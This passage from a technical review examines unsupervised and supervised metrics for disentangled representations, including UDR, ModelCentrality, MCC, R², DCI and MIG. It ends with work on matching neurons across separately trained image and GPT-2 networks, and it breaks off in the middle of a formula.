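UDR also predicted performance on two later tasks. In the first, a classifier trained on the latents was judged on fairness, meaning how little its predictions change when an irrelevant factor changes. The Lasso version of UDR had an average correlation of 0.8 with fairness, compared with the 0.72 that other researchers had reported for supervised metrics. In the second, an agent used the latents to plan how to sort coloured shapes. Duan and colleagues used the Spearman version for this task, and it had a correlation of 0.56 with how quickly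 the agent learned. Each version was used in only one of the two tests, so these results don't show which is better.

### High scores for incomplete models

Duan and colleagues describe several limits of UDR. One is a herd effect, in which a model's score depends on the models it is compared with. A single disentangled model among 49 entangled copies would get a low score because none of the others would match it. They therefore recommend using the all-to-all version to choose one model, and comparing models within each setting to choose the settings. Another limit is that UDR needs many trained copies, while a supervised metric needs one.

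UDR's most consequential limitation is that it does not penalise a model for missing factors. Duan and colleagues found that models with only some of the factors often scored higher than models with all of them, because the training methods achieve cleaner separation by dropping factors. On ImageNet, even standard VAEs captured only the coarsest features of the photographs, yet some β-VAEs had UDR scores above 0.6 because the little they had learned was similar across models.

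This became an obstacle once researchers used UDR to guide training. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) trained a population of VAEs, repeatedly replacing low-scoring settings with variations on the better ones. Each member consisted of five copies with the same settings, so they could compute its UDR. The models consistently learned only the factors with the largest effect on the image, and further training added no others. In one example, the UDR was 0.899, but MIG was 0.198 and DCI disentanglement was 0.210. MIG averages over all the factors, so every missing factor lowers it.

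Estermann and colleagues used this behaviour to find the factors that a model had missed. They selected a part of the dataset in which the learned factors barely varied and trained new models on it, so that those models had to learn other factors. Repeating this gave approximate labels for most of the factors, and a final model trained with those labels scored higher on MIG and DCI disentanglement than earlier unsupervised methods. UDR reliably indicated whether the learned factors were separate, but finding the rest required a different procedure.

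One can guard against the problem when choosing among finished models by reporting each model's number of informative latents next to its score and comparing only models for which that number is similar. Duan and colleagues suggest much the same.

### The objection from GANs

In *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2020) tested UDR on generative adversarial networks (GANs), although its theory was developed for VAEs. A GAN trains a generator to turn random codes into images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their model, InfoGAN-CR, also trains an encoder to recover five of the codes from the image, and encourages each code to change the image in a distinct way. They trained 76 of these models on dSprites and ranked them with both versions of UDR and with seven supervised metrics. Neither version's rankings correlated more than very weakly with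 the supervised rankings.

They also proposed an alternative, ModelCentrality, which starts from the same premise as UDR, that good models resemble one another. To compare models i and j, it treats j's codes as if they were the true factors:

1. Generate images with model j, so that their codes are known.
2. Pass the images through model i's encoder.
3. Compute the FactorVAE metric for i's latents, with j's codes as the factors.
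4. Repeat with i and j exchanged, and average the two results.

A model's centrality is its average similarity to all the others, and the method selects the model with the highest. On the same 76 models, ModelCentrality correlated strongly with all the supervised metrics. It uses one of those metrics to measure similarity, which explains some of this correlation but not its agreement with the other six.

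The table gives the supervised scores of the models that each method selected on dSprites. SAP, like MIG, compares the best latent for each factor with the second-best. Explicitness measures how well the latents predict the factors, and modularity measures whether each latent depends on only one factor. The last row averages 50 InfoGAN-CR runs whose settings Lin and colleagues tuned using labels.

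| Models and selection method | FactorVAE metric | DCI | SAP | Explicitness | Modularity | MIG | β-VAE metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE, UDR Lasso | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| FactorVAE, UDR Spearman | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| FactorVAE, ModelCentrality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| InfoGAN-CR, UDR Lasso | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
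| InfoGAN-CR, UDR Spearman | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| InfoGAN-CR, ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| InfoGAN-CR, tuned average | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

For InfoGAN-CR, both versions of UDR chose models that were no better than an average tuned run on any of the seven metrics, while ModelCentrality chose a better model on all seven. The two versions of UDR again performed similarly.

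Lin and colleagues give three reasons why the Lasso version fails. First, the score depends on the penalty λ, which the two-latent example confirms. With λ = 0.1, a perfect match scores 0.9 and the rotation 0.30. With λ = 0.5, they score 0.5 and 0.10. If cross-validation picks a different λ for different pairs of models, their scores can change for reasons unrelated to disentanglement. Second, Lasso captures only linear relations, while the relation between two perfectly disentangled models may be highly nonlinear. Third, Lasso doesn't extend to discrete codes, such as a code for three shapes.

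None of the three explains the result well. The Spearman version has no penalty and does not assume linearity, but it failed just as badly. Lin and colleagues dismiss it as inferior to Lasso, but the reported difference was 0.01. Discrete codes can't be the main cause either, since all five codes in these models were continuous, although the shape factor in the data was discrete.

A more likely explanation is that both versions of UDR reward latents that rise and fall together, while the FactorVAE metric doesn't. If one model's latent is the square of another's code, and the code is symmetric around zero, both versions give 0. The FactorVAE metric still counts the latent as a match, because holding the code fixed also fixes its square, so that latent varies least. The same is true of circular and unordered factors, and dSprites has one of each. This would explain why ModelCentrality could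 detect agreement among good GANs that both versions of UDR missed, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. The filter for informative latents may add to the problem, because it requires an encoder that gives a variance as well as a mean.

The results for VAEs are harder to reconcile. Lin and colleagues also trained 40 FactorVAE models on dSprites and found that UDR correlated only weakly with the supervised metrics, while ModelCentrality correlated strongly with them on the same models. The four settings averaged between 0.79 and 0.83 on the FactorVAE metric, so the models differed little and any ranking of them would be noisy. But ModelCentrality's strong correlations show that the differences were still large enough to detect.

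Duan and colleagues had noticed that no FactorVAE model on dSprites got a high UDR score, and took this as a sign that none of the settings worked well for that dataset. They also showed examples of models that looked entangled but got high scores from the supervised metrics. In one pair, a TC-VAE and a β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751) but different UDR scores (0.444 and 0.607). The β-VAE looked more disentangled when they varied one latent at a time. Lin and colleagues treat the supervised metrics as the standard and conclude that UDR is wrong. A few examples judged by eye are not enough to settle whether UDR or the supervised metrics are right, and Duan and colleagues' averages of 0.53 to 0.60 came from three model classes, which evidently did not include FactorVAE. UDR's record is good for the β-VAE, TC-VAE and DIP-VAE, doubtful for FactorVAE and poor for GANs.

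### Face neurons

Researchers have since used UDR, usually without comparing its two versions. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses rank correlation and regression for different purposes. The study tested whether single neurons encode the same features of faces as single latents in a disentangled model. It used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, made while the monkeys looked at 2,100 faces.

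Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of these faces, with 40 values of β and ten copies of each. They scored each model with the Spearman version of UDR, using the nine other copies with the same β, and kept 51 of the highest-scoring models. No neural data entered this choice. They then used Lasso regression to predict each neuron from all of a model's latents, and measured how concentrated the weights were. If p_d is latent d's share of the total absolute weight for a neuron, and D is the number of latents, the neuron's alignment is

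1 + Σ_d p_d log_D p_d

This is 1 if a single latent has all the weight and 0 if all D latents share it equally. The model's overall score weights each neuron by its share of the total regression weight.

The selected β-VAEs had higher alignment than all the alternatives, including standard VAEs, a face-recognition network and a hand-built model of faces. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons' responses with random mixtures of those responses, alignment dropped, which suggests that the latents matched the neurons themselves and not just the space they span. Across all 400 models, UDR and alignment had a Pearson correlation of 0.96.

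That figure is striking because one score compares models only with one another and the other compares them with a brain. But part of it may come from the number of active latents. Each model had 50 latents, and a high β left as few as ten active. With D = 50, a neuron whose weights are spread evenly over ten latents has an alignment of 0.41, while one whose weights are spread evenly over all 50 has an alignment of 0. Fewer active latents can therefore raise the alignment even if the neuron doesn't favour any one of them, and they tend to raise UDR too. Higgins and colleagues report that the relation also held among models with the same β, where the number of active latents should vary less, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

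They checked the result with a second score that needs no regression. For each neuron, they divided its highest Pearson correlation with any informative latent by the sum of its correlations with all of them. The β-VAEs again scored highest. This ratio has the same weakness, since its lowest possible value is 1/10 with ten latents and 1/50 with 50.

A further test, prediction on new faces, avoids the problem. Higgins and colleagues matched each latent one-to-one with a neuron by Pearson correlation, predicted the latent from that neuron alone, and fed the predictions into the model's decoder. On 62 faces the models had not seen in training, single neurons predicted the β-VAE's latents more accurately than those of any other model. Twelve neurons were enough to produce recognisable faces. This is better evidence for a match between single dimensions than a correlation between two summary scores,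 because a latent that mixed several neurons' features would have been hard to predict from any one neuron.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

UDR, first used on image models, has also been used on language models. Joshi and colleagues used it to choose hyperparameters, including the learning rates, for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn concepts from the differences between pairs of texts. They chose these without concept labels, which they kept for evaluating the finished models. They expand the acronym as "Unsupervised Diversity Ranking".

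The theory suits UDR better here than for GANs. Under the theorem's assumptions, the dimensions of any two correctly trained copies must match except for order and scale. They would therefore be linearly related, so Lin and colleagues' objection to Lasso's linearity would not apply, and Spearman's coefficient would work equally well.

Agreement between copies is evidence of a good setting only if copies trained with bad settings disagree, and the theorem does not show that they do. Two autoencoders with too strong a sparsity constraint might both learn the same few concepts and ignore the others, as Estermann and colleagues' image models did. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many latent dimensions as there are varying concepts. Nobody knows the number of concepts in ordinary text, so in their experiments on language models, Joshi and colleagues used as many dimensions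 as the language model's activations have. If that is more than the number of concepts, copies could agree on every concept but use the extra dimensions differently, and a low UDR would then be hard to interpret.

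## Scoring the recovery of known factors

The supervised metrics that Lin and colleagues used to judge UDR compare learned dimensions with known factors. Researchers also use such metrics to test theorems about the conditions under which a trained encoder recovers the factors behind its data, up to some allowed transformation. The proofs usually assume unlimited data and perfect training, so researchers check the results on synthetic data.

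They draw values for d factors z and turn them into an observation x = g(z), such as an image. They then train an encoder f on the observations alone and compare its m learned dimensions with the factors. The encoder *identifies* the factors up to a class of allowed transformations if

f(g(z)) = h(z)

for some h in that class. Ideally, a score would be 1 for every h in the class that the theorem names, and lower for anything outside it.

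In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues tested whether the usual scores behave this way. They searched major machine learning conferences from 2020 to 2025 for papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that try to recover hidden variables from data. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

### MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement

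MCC applies one-to-one matching to the learned dimensions and the factors. With equal numbers of both,

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

where ẑ are the learned dimensions, π runs over all ways of pairing them with the factors, and corr is Pearson's or Spearman's coefficient. R² comes from a regression that predicts each factor from all the learned dimensions together, averaged over the factors.

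DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that come from one set of predictors. For every factor, one trains a predictor on all the learned dimensions and records how much each dimension contributes. The results fill an importance matrix M, where Mᵢⱼ is the importance of dimension i for factor j. Dividing each row by its total gives shares pᵢⱼ, and the disentanglement of dimension i is

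Dᵢ = 1 + (1/ln d) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

The score Dᵢ for dimension i is 1 if the dimension helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of the importance matrix to measure whether each factor depends on a single dimension. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

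The scale of DCI disentanglement depends on the number of factors. A dimension with 80% of its importance on one factor and 20% on another scores 0.69 if there are five factors and 0.28 if there are two.

The table gives all four scores for two independent, normally distributed factors, a and b. The regressions are linear, and the importances are the absolute weights on standardised dimensions.

| Learned dimensions | Pearson MCC | Spearman MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
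|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and −2a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a³ and b³ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| a + b/2 and a/2 + b | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |
| (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Each score suits theorems that guarantee recovery of the factors up to the transformations that the score ignores. Pearson MCC ignores reordering and rescaling of the dimensions. Spearman MCC also ignores a separate monotonic function applied to each dimension, and linear R² ignores invertible linear mixing. DCI disentanglement is meant for cases where each dimension follows one factor, though several dimensions may follow the same factor, and its value depends on the predictor used to compute it.

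In the last row, the encoder has lost half of the factors, but only R² reflects the loss. MCC (averaged over matched pairs) and DCI disentanglement are still perfect.

Joshi and colleagues built their test cases in much the same way. They drew factors, applied a known formula to them and treated the result as the representation. Because they trained no encoders, any wrong score had to come from the measure. By default they used 1,000 samples and five factors, repeated each test with five random seeds, and held out 20% of the samples for the measures that need a predictor. However, trained encoders may fail in messier ways than these formulas do.

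### Why correlated factors distort MCC

Many theorems allow the factors to be correlated, as size and weight usually are. The factors' correlation says nothing about the encoder, so it shouldn't affect the score. To see why it affects MCC, take two factors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and an encoder that mixes a fraction ε of each into the other, with ε between 0 and 1:

ẑ₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and ẑ₂ = εz₁ + z₂

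The covariance of z₁ with ẑ₁ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of ẑ₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Their correlation is therefore

r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

By symmetry, z₂ and ẑ₂ have the same correlation. The opposite pairing replaces the numerator with ε + ρ. Its absolute value is never larger than 1 + ερ, because the difference and the sum of the two numerators are (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) and (1 + ε)(1 + ρ), neither of which is negative. MCC is therefore equal to r. (Joshi and colleagues include a third factor that the encoder leaves unmixed, which makes it (1 + 2r)/3.)

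The reason for the distortion is easier to see in the share of variance that the match leaves unexplained:

1 − r² = ε²(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ε² + 2ερ)

The factor 1 − ρ² is the variance of the part of z₂ that z₁ does not predict. Only this part makes the mixture differ from a copy of z₁. As the correlation approaches 1 or −1, it disappears, and MCC approaches 1 even though the encoder's formula hasn't changed. With ε = 0.5, the scores are:

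| Correlation between factors | Pearson MCC | Spearman MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

Using rank correlation doesn't help here, because the relations are already linear. The lowest value of r is √(1 − ε²), at ρ = −ε. An encoder can also lose a factor with little effect on the score. If both learned dimensions are z₁ + z₂, no predictor can recover the difference between the factors, but the MCC is 0.97 when the factors have a correlation of 0.9.

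Joshi and colleagues go too far in stating, as a general result, that MCC tends to 1 for a linearly mixed encoder at both extremes of correlation. For the sum and difference in the earlier table, the matched correlations are √((1 + ρ)/2) and √((1 − ρ)/2). At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.97 and 0.22, so MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60, and it tends to 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. It falls because one learned dimension contains only the difference between the two factors, which shrinks as they become nearly identical. MCC does approach 1 for most other mixes, and it rose as high as 0.97 in the experiments with random mixes. The bias also grew with the number of factors. A reader who sees only the MCC can't tell how large the distortion is, and can't always tell its direction.

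DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem. With ten factors, it was close to zero for nearly every mixed encoder, whatever the correlation. For the encoder with ε = 0.5, the regression must subtract half of ẑ₂ from ẑ₁ (and rescale) to recover z₁ exactly, so the importances are in the ratio 2 to 1 and the score is 0.08. Even with ε = 0.1, where MCC is 0.995 for independent factors, DCI disentanglement is only 0.56.

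Joshi and colleagues call these low scores false negatives, which is accurate if the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear mixture of the factors. If it guarantees that each factor is recovered separately, a low score is correct, though it would be more useful if it distinguished slight mixing from thorough mixing.

They also varied how entangled the encoder was, as measured by the mixing matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. MCC changed with the factors' correlation but not with the condition number. This is weaker evidence against MCC than it seems, because the condition number measures uneven stretching, and a rotation can mix the factors thoroughly and still have a condition number of 1.

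### What R² can and cannot detect

R² stays at 1 for any invertible linear mix of the factors, however correlated they are, because the regression can undo the mix for every input. It is stable under correlation because it tests a weaker property than MCC does. An R² of 1 supports a theorem about recovery up to a linear mix, but not the further claim that each dimension follows one factor.

The stability also depends on the encoder keeping every factor. If it keeps one of two independent factors and drops the other, the average R² is 0.5. If the two factors have a correlation of ρ, the kept factor explains a share ρ² of the dropped factor's variance, so the average rises to (1 + ρ²)/2, or 0.91 at ρ = 0.9. Joshi and colleagues found the same effect in their test of dropped factors, although their summary table lists R² as unaffected by correlation.

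### Missing and redundant factors

That test used encoders that kept some of ten factors unmixed and omitted the rest. Both versions of MCC were 1.0 even when the encoder kept a single factor, because they scored only the pairs that one-to-one matching could form. With independent factors, R² was close to the fraction kept, so one factor out of ten gave about 0.1. MCC is easy to correct by counting every unmatched factor as zero, which would also give 0.1. An MCC score is therefore hard to interpret unless its user says how unmatched factors were treated.

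Joshi and colleagues report incompatible results for DCI disentanglement when an encoder drops independent factors. They prove that the score tends to 1, since no dimension has any importance for a factor it can't predict, but in their experiment it declined steadily as more factors went missing. This may be because common decision-tree software scales the importances for each target to sum to one, even when the prediction is worthless. If an encoder keeps five of ten factors, and the importance for each missing factor spreads evenly over the five dimensions, the score drops to 0.35. The size of the penalty would then depend on a software default. Reporting informativeness as well avoids the problem, because informativeness falls whenever a factor is missing.

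An encoder can safely leave out factors that other factors determine. An electrical circuit has a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage, but the temperature determines the resistance, and the voltage is the current times the resistance, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good score would penalise an encoder for losing either of those two but not for leaving out the others.

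The results depended on the kind of redundancy. When the encoder omitted a factor that was the cube of another, R² and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, because a predictor could recover the missing factor from the other. When the missing factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, both scores fell just as they did for an independent factor.

This failure is unavoidable for a linear predictor in some cases, because the product of two independent factors with mean zero is uncorrelated with either factor. A flexible predictor with enough data could learn to multiply, so the conclusion that no current measure detects such redundancy applies only to the predictors and sample sizes tested. MCC was 1.0 throughout, so it made no distinctions.

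Redundancy between factors can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If one factor is the cube of another and the encoder stores both, a tree-based predictor can use either dimension to predict either factor. If it split the importance equally between the two dimensions, DCI disentanglement would be 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with 20. Joshi and colleagues observed such a dip, which shrank as the number of factors grew and persisted with more samples.

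Lasso avoids the dip because each factor has an exact linear copy among the dimensions, so the other dimension has nothing useful to add. The paper's explanation is that a normal variable and its cube are uncorrelated, but their correlation is 0.77.

### More dimensions than factors

Researchers rarely know how many factors real data has, so they tend to give an encoder more dimensions than it needs. Joshi and colleagues tested four ways the encoder might use the extra dimensions, with up to ten dimensions per factor.

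Every measure scored rescaled copies of single factors correctly. In another construction, the encoder represented each factor with several dimensions of its own, such as the sine and cosine of its value. This preserved all the information, and no dimension mixed two factors. But MCC matches only one dimension to each factor, so Pearson MCC was about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor and about 0.65 with ten. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, which is correct if a factor may occupy several dimensions, as Higgins and colleagues' definition allows.

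When every dimension was a linear mix of all the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, and MCC also rose. Neither increase reflects better separation, since each dimension is as mixed as before. A larger set of random mixes is more likely to include some that lie close to a single factor. With five independent factors, the best of five random mixes has an average correlation of 0.68 with a given factor, and the best of 50 has 0.90. One-to-one matching selects these dimensions, and a predictor that relies on a few inputs will concentrate its importance on them. Unlike the chance correlations in a random encoder, this effect remains however many samples there are.

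The fourth construction kept one nonlinear dimension per factor and added others that combined several factors, such as products. R² fell sharply as more of these were added, plausibly because products of factors occasionally take very large values, which can ruin predictions on held-out samples. Joshi and colleagues describe R² as robust to surplus dimensions in one summary and as not robust to them in another, and this result fits the second description better.

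The measures still separated mixed encoders from unmixed ones with only two dimensions per factor, 20 factors and 1,600 samples. For encoders with a larger surplus of dimensions, Joshi and colleagues recommend using several measures and comparing each score with that of an encoder that has as many dimensions as factors.

### When each dimension is a nonlinear function of one factor

This is the case that should separate the two versions of MCC. Joshi and colleagues blended a rescaled factor with a nonlinear function h of the same factor:

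ẑⱼ = (1 − α)sⱼzⱼ + αhⱼ(zⱼ)

Here sⱼ is a scale, and α runs from 0 (linear) to 1 (fully nonlinear). Spearman MCC and DCI disentanglement barely changed as α increased, so the paper recommends them for theorems that allow a separate function on each dimension.

How far Pearson MCC falls depends on the function. In their circuit example, the encoder applies a different function to each quantity. If the four quantities were independent and had standard normal distributions, the scores would be:

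| Stored function | Pearson correlation with the factor | Spearman correlation | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh z | 0.96 | 1 | 0.93 |
| z³ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| ∛z | 0.93 | 1 | 0.86 |
| sinh z | 0.92 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 |

Pearson MCC alone doesn't distinguish nonlinear distortion of individual factors from linear mixing between them. It is 0.90 when each dimension is a monotonic but nonlinear function of one factor, and 0.89 for the linear mix with ε = 0.5. Spearman MCC does distinguish them, because it is 1 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. A clear gap between the two scores therefore suggests that the encoder has distorted the factors nonlinearly. If both are low by a similar amount, mixing is more likely, although a non-monotonic function of a single factor would also lower both.

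More extreme functions widen the gap. An encoder that stores e²ᶻ has a Pearson correlation of only 0.27 with a standard normal factor.

### Flexible predictors and general dependence measures

Two alternatives try to detect a wider range of relations than linear R² and Spearman MCC do.

One option is to replace the linear regression with a flexible predictor. Gradient-boosted trees, the usual choice for DCI, add up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. A tree can follow a curve by cutting a dimension into intervals, and a dimension's importance is how much the cuts on it reduce the error. DCI disentanglement can then give a full score to a³ and b³, and even to a sine and cosine.

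This flexibility makes the result depend on the predictor. Trees and Lasso can give different scores to a perfect encoder with redundant factors, as in the example of the cube. The choice of predictor matters more for R², because a sufficiently flexible predictor with enough data reaches 1 for *any* representation that keeps all the information, including one that scrambles the factors nonlinearly. A nonlinear R² therefore can't confirm a theorem about recovery up to a linear mix. Joshi and colleagues call their predictor linear in some passages and nonlinear in another, which makes their R² results harder to interpret.

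The other alternative keeps one-to-one matching but replaces the correlation with a general measure of dependence. The randomized dependence coefficient (RDC) ranks the values in both columns, passes the ranks through random sine functions, and finds the weighted sum of the outputs for each column that makes the two sums correlate most. In principle it can detect a U-shaped relation, which both versions of MCC miss.

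Joshi and colleagues found that MCC with RDC inflated the scores of random encoders more than any other measure they tested, and the inflation persisted as the sample grew. For nonlinear encoders, it also needed about 1,000 samples to match the ordinary versions of MCC. This is to be expected of a coefficient that searches over many functions, since some will fit noise.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Invertible functions leave it unchanged, so in principle it should be ideal for nonlinear encoders. In practice, the mutual information gap (MIG) was below 1 even when independent factors were recovered perfectly, and measures of this kind performed poorly on nonlinear functions of single factors. The probable cause is error in estimating mutual information from a finite sample.

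MIG also fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 for a perfect encoder as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99, because the second-best dimension for each factor became informative too, narrowing the gap that MIG measures. With 50 samples, MIG returned no valid score.

Given these results, Spearman MCC is hard to improve on for continuous factors with a natural order. The flexible measures are worth their added complexity mainly when a factor may be encoded across several dimensions or relate non-monotonically to a single one.

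### MCC and R² reported together

Some recent studies report both MCC and R², which is informative if the scores are compared with what the study's theorem guarantees. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) studied contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar outputs to related inputs and different outputs to unrelated ones. Their factors were the three coordinates of a point on a sphere. They proved that if related inputs can differ in every factor, the best possible encoder recovers the points up to a rotation or reflection.

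They tested this with five ways of turning points into observations. A standard network reached an R² of 0.99 or 1.00 in every case, but its average MCC was between 0.78 and 0.86. These lower scores are consistent with the theorem. For points spread evenly over a sphere, the correlations between the original and rotated coordinates are the entries of the rotation matrix, and a random rotation gives an average MCC of 0.83. The five reported values also average 0.83, as one would expect if the network recovered the points exactly except for a random rotation.

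MCC can also reveal success that R² misses. In one of the five cases, the observations twisted the sphere into a spiral, and Zaliaduonis and colleagues also trained a network whose structure mirrored the inverse of that twist. This network and the standard one both had an R² of 1.00, but its MCC was 0.999, compared with 0.858 for the standard network. It had recovered the individual coordinates, probably because its structure singled out particular axes. It did so even though related inputs in that experiment always shared one coordinate, a restriction that reduced the standard network's R² to 0.72.

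Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, aimed for stronger recovery. They trained a small network to extract a system's physical state from the internal values of a video-generating model, without changing that model. If the data meet its assumptions, their theory guarantees recovery up to reordering and a separate invertible function on each dimension. They reported Pearson MCC and the R² from a *nonlinear* regression.

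On videos of a simulated falling body, Sandilya and colleagues' two best versions had MCCs of 0.69 and 0.70, with R² above 0.99. On a robotics dataset, both versions had an MCC of 0.68 and an R² of 1.00. The researchers conclude that the representations keep nearly all the information about the state, although individual dimensions don't correspond one-to-one with physical variables.

The first half of that conclusion follows from the R². The second half is less certain, because Pearson MCC penalises nonlinear functions of individual factors even though the theory allows them, and nonlinear R² can be high even when the factors are mixed in ways the theory rules out. Cubing every factor would by itself reduce Pearson MCC to 0.77, so an MCC of 0.70 may reflect nonlinear functions, mixing or both. The variables of a physical system are also often correlated, which distorts MCC further. Reporting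 Spearman MCC as well would have been an easy way to narrow down the cause.

The same two versions also recovered exactly which variables of the falling body influence which others at the next time step. This result doesn't settle the question about single dimensions, because Sandilya and colleagues first aligned the representation with the known state variables.

In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first give conditions under which the learned dimensions as a group are an invertible function of the factors. They then add conditions, including independent factors and a sparse relation between factors and observations, under which each factor has its own dimension. They also evaluate the two kinds of recovery separately. A nonlinear R² is suitable evidence for the first kind, while the second needs a score computed on single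 dimensions, such as Spearman MCC.

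## Matching neurons between separately trained networks

Ordinary networks have no list of known factors to score their dimensions against, but researchers can train a network several times and look for dimensions that recur. If separately trained networks share individual neurons, a finding about a neuron in one network may hold for its counterpart in the others. If they share only the space their neurons span, findings have to be about directions or subspaces instead. Applying both matching and regression to the same networks helps distinguish these cases.

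### Correlation and Lasso on the same networks

In 2015, Li and colleagues matched neurons between four separately trained networks, and later studies of neuron matching build on their work. The networks closely follow AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in an image. Li and colleagues treated each filter as one unit and collected its responses across positions in the ImageNet validation images.

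With semi-matching, which lets units share a partner, the best pairs in conv1 had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3. One-to-one matching gave most units the same partner, but those given a different one often had a much lower correlation. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks share a core of features, and that each also has rarer features with no single-unit counterpart in the other.

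Most deeper layers matched less well. The table shows the share of units in one network that have no good match in another, and the errors of the Lasso regressions described below.

| Layer | Units | No partner with a correlation above 0.5 | Error with no penalty | Lowest error | Error with strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
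| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

Pearson's correlation can miss nonlinear relations, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information. They sorted each unit's values into bins that each held 5% of them, with an extra bin for values at or near zero, and counted how often each pair of bins occurred together. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. Because the bins follow percentiles, the estimate depends almost entirely on ranks, so the comparison roughly tests whether a rank-based measure would choose the same partners. The test is weak because the eight best pairs have correlations near 1, where almost any measure would agree, and the doubtful cases are among the pairs with lower correlations.

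Li and colleagues then used Lasso to predict each unit in one network from all the units in the same layer of another. In conv1, penalties of up to 0.001 barely changed the error, even though most of the weights were zero. With a penalty of about 0.0025, each prediction used an average of 4.7 of the 96 units and the error was 0.235. In conv2, with a penalty of 0.001, each prediction used an average of 2.5 of the 256 units and the error was 0.392.

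These regressions revealed small groups of units that one-to-one matching had missed. Some units without a good partner could be predicted from a few units in the other network together. Li and colleagues show two such units in conv1, each predicted from only three units. They also clustered the units of both networks by repeatedly merging the pair with the largest regression weight. Most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network, as one-to-one matching would suggest. Some larger clusters contained four units from each, which appeared to span the same four-dimensional subspace along different axes. Li and colleagues conclude that the first two layers contain both features that belong to single units and features spread over a few units.

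The conclusion is stronger for conv1 than for conv2. The strongest penalties should remove nearly all the weights, and the errors under them are close to 0.5, so 0.5 is probably the error from always predicting the mean. If so, the sparse regressions explain about half of the variance in conv1 but only about a fifth in conv2. A prediction that uses 2.5 units and explains a fifth of the variance gives little evidence about where the rest of the information is.

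The regressions for conv3 to conv5 performed poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why, but suggest that the networks may have learned different things or that the optimisation may have found poor weights. The table's results for conv5 better support the second explanation. A quarter of conv5 units had a single partner with a correlation above 0.5, which alone would explain at least a quarter of the unit's variance. Yet the regression with no penalty had a slightly higher error than the one with almost no weights. Properly fitted least squares can't do worse than its best single predictor on the fitting data, and with millions of image positions, overfitting would be negligible. The poor results for the deeper layers are therefore not good evidence that they lack a shared space.

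### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for matching neurons in the MLP layers of transformers. These layers apply the activation function GELU to each neuron separately, so their axes are more likely to be meaningful than those of the residual stream. However, such a function only encourages features to align with the axes, and they often don't (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

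Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a large collection of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest Pearson correlation with any neuron in another copy, whatever its layer. They then repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. A neuron's *excess correlation* is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other copies:

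excessᵢ = average over copies m of [ maxⱼ r(i, j) − maxⱼ r(i, j′) ]

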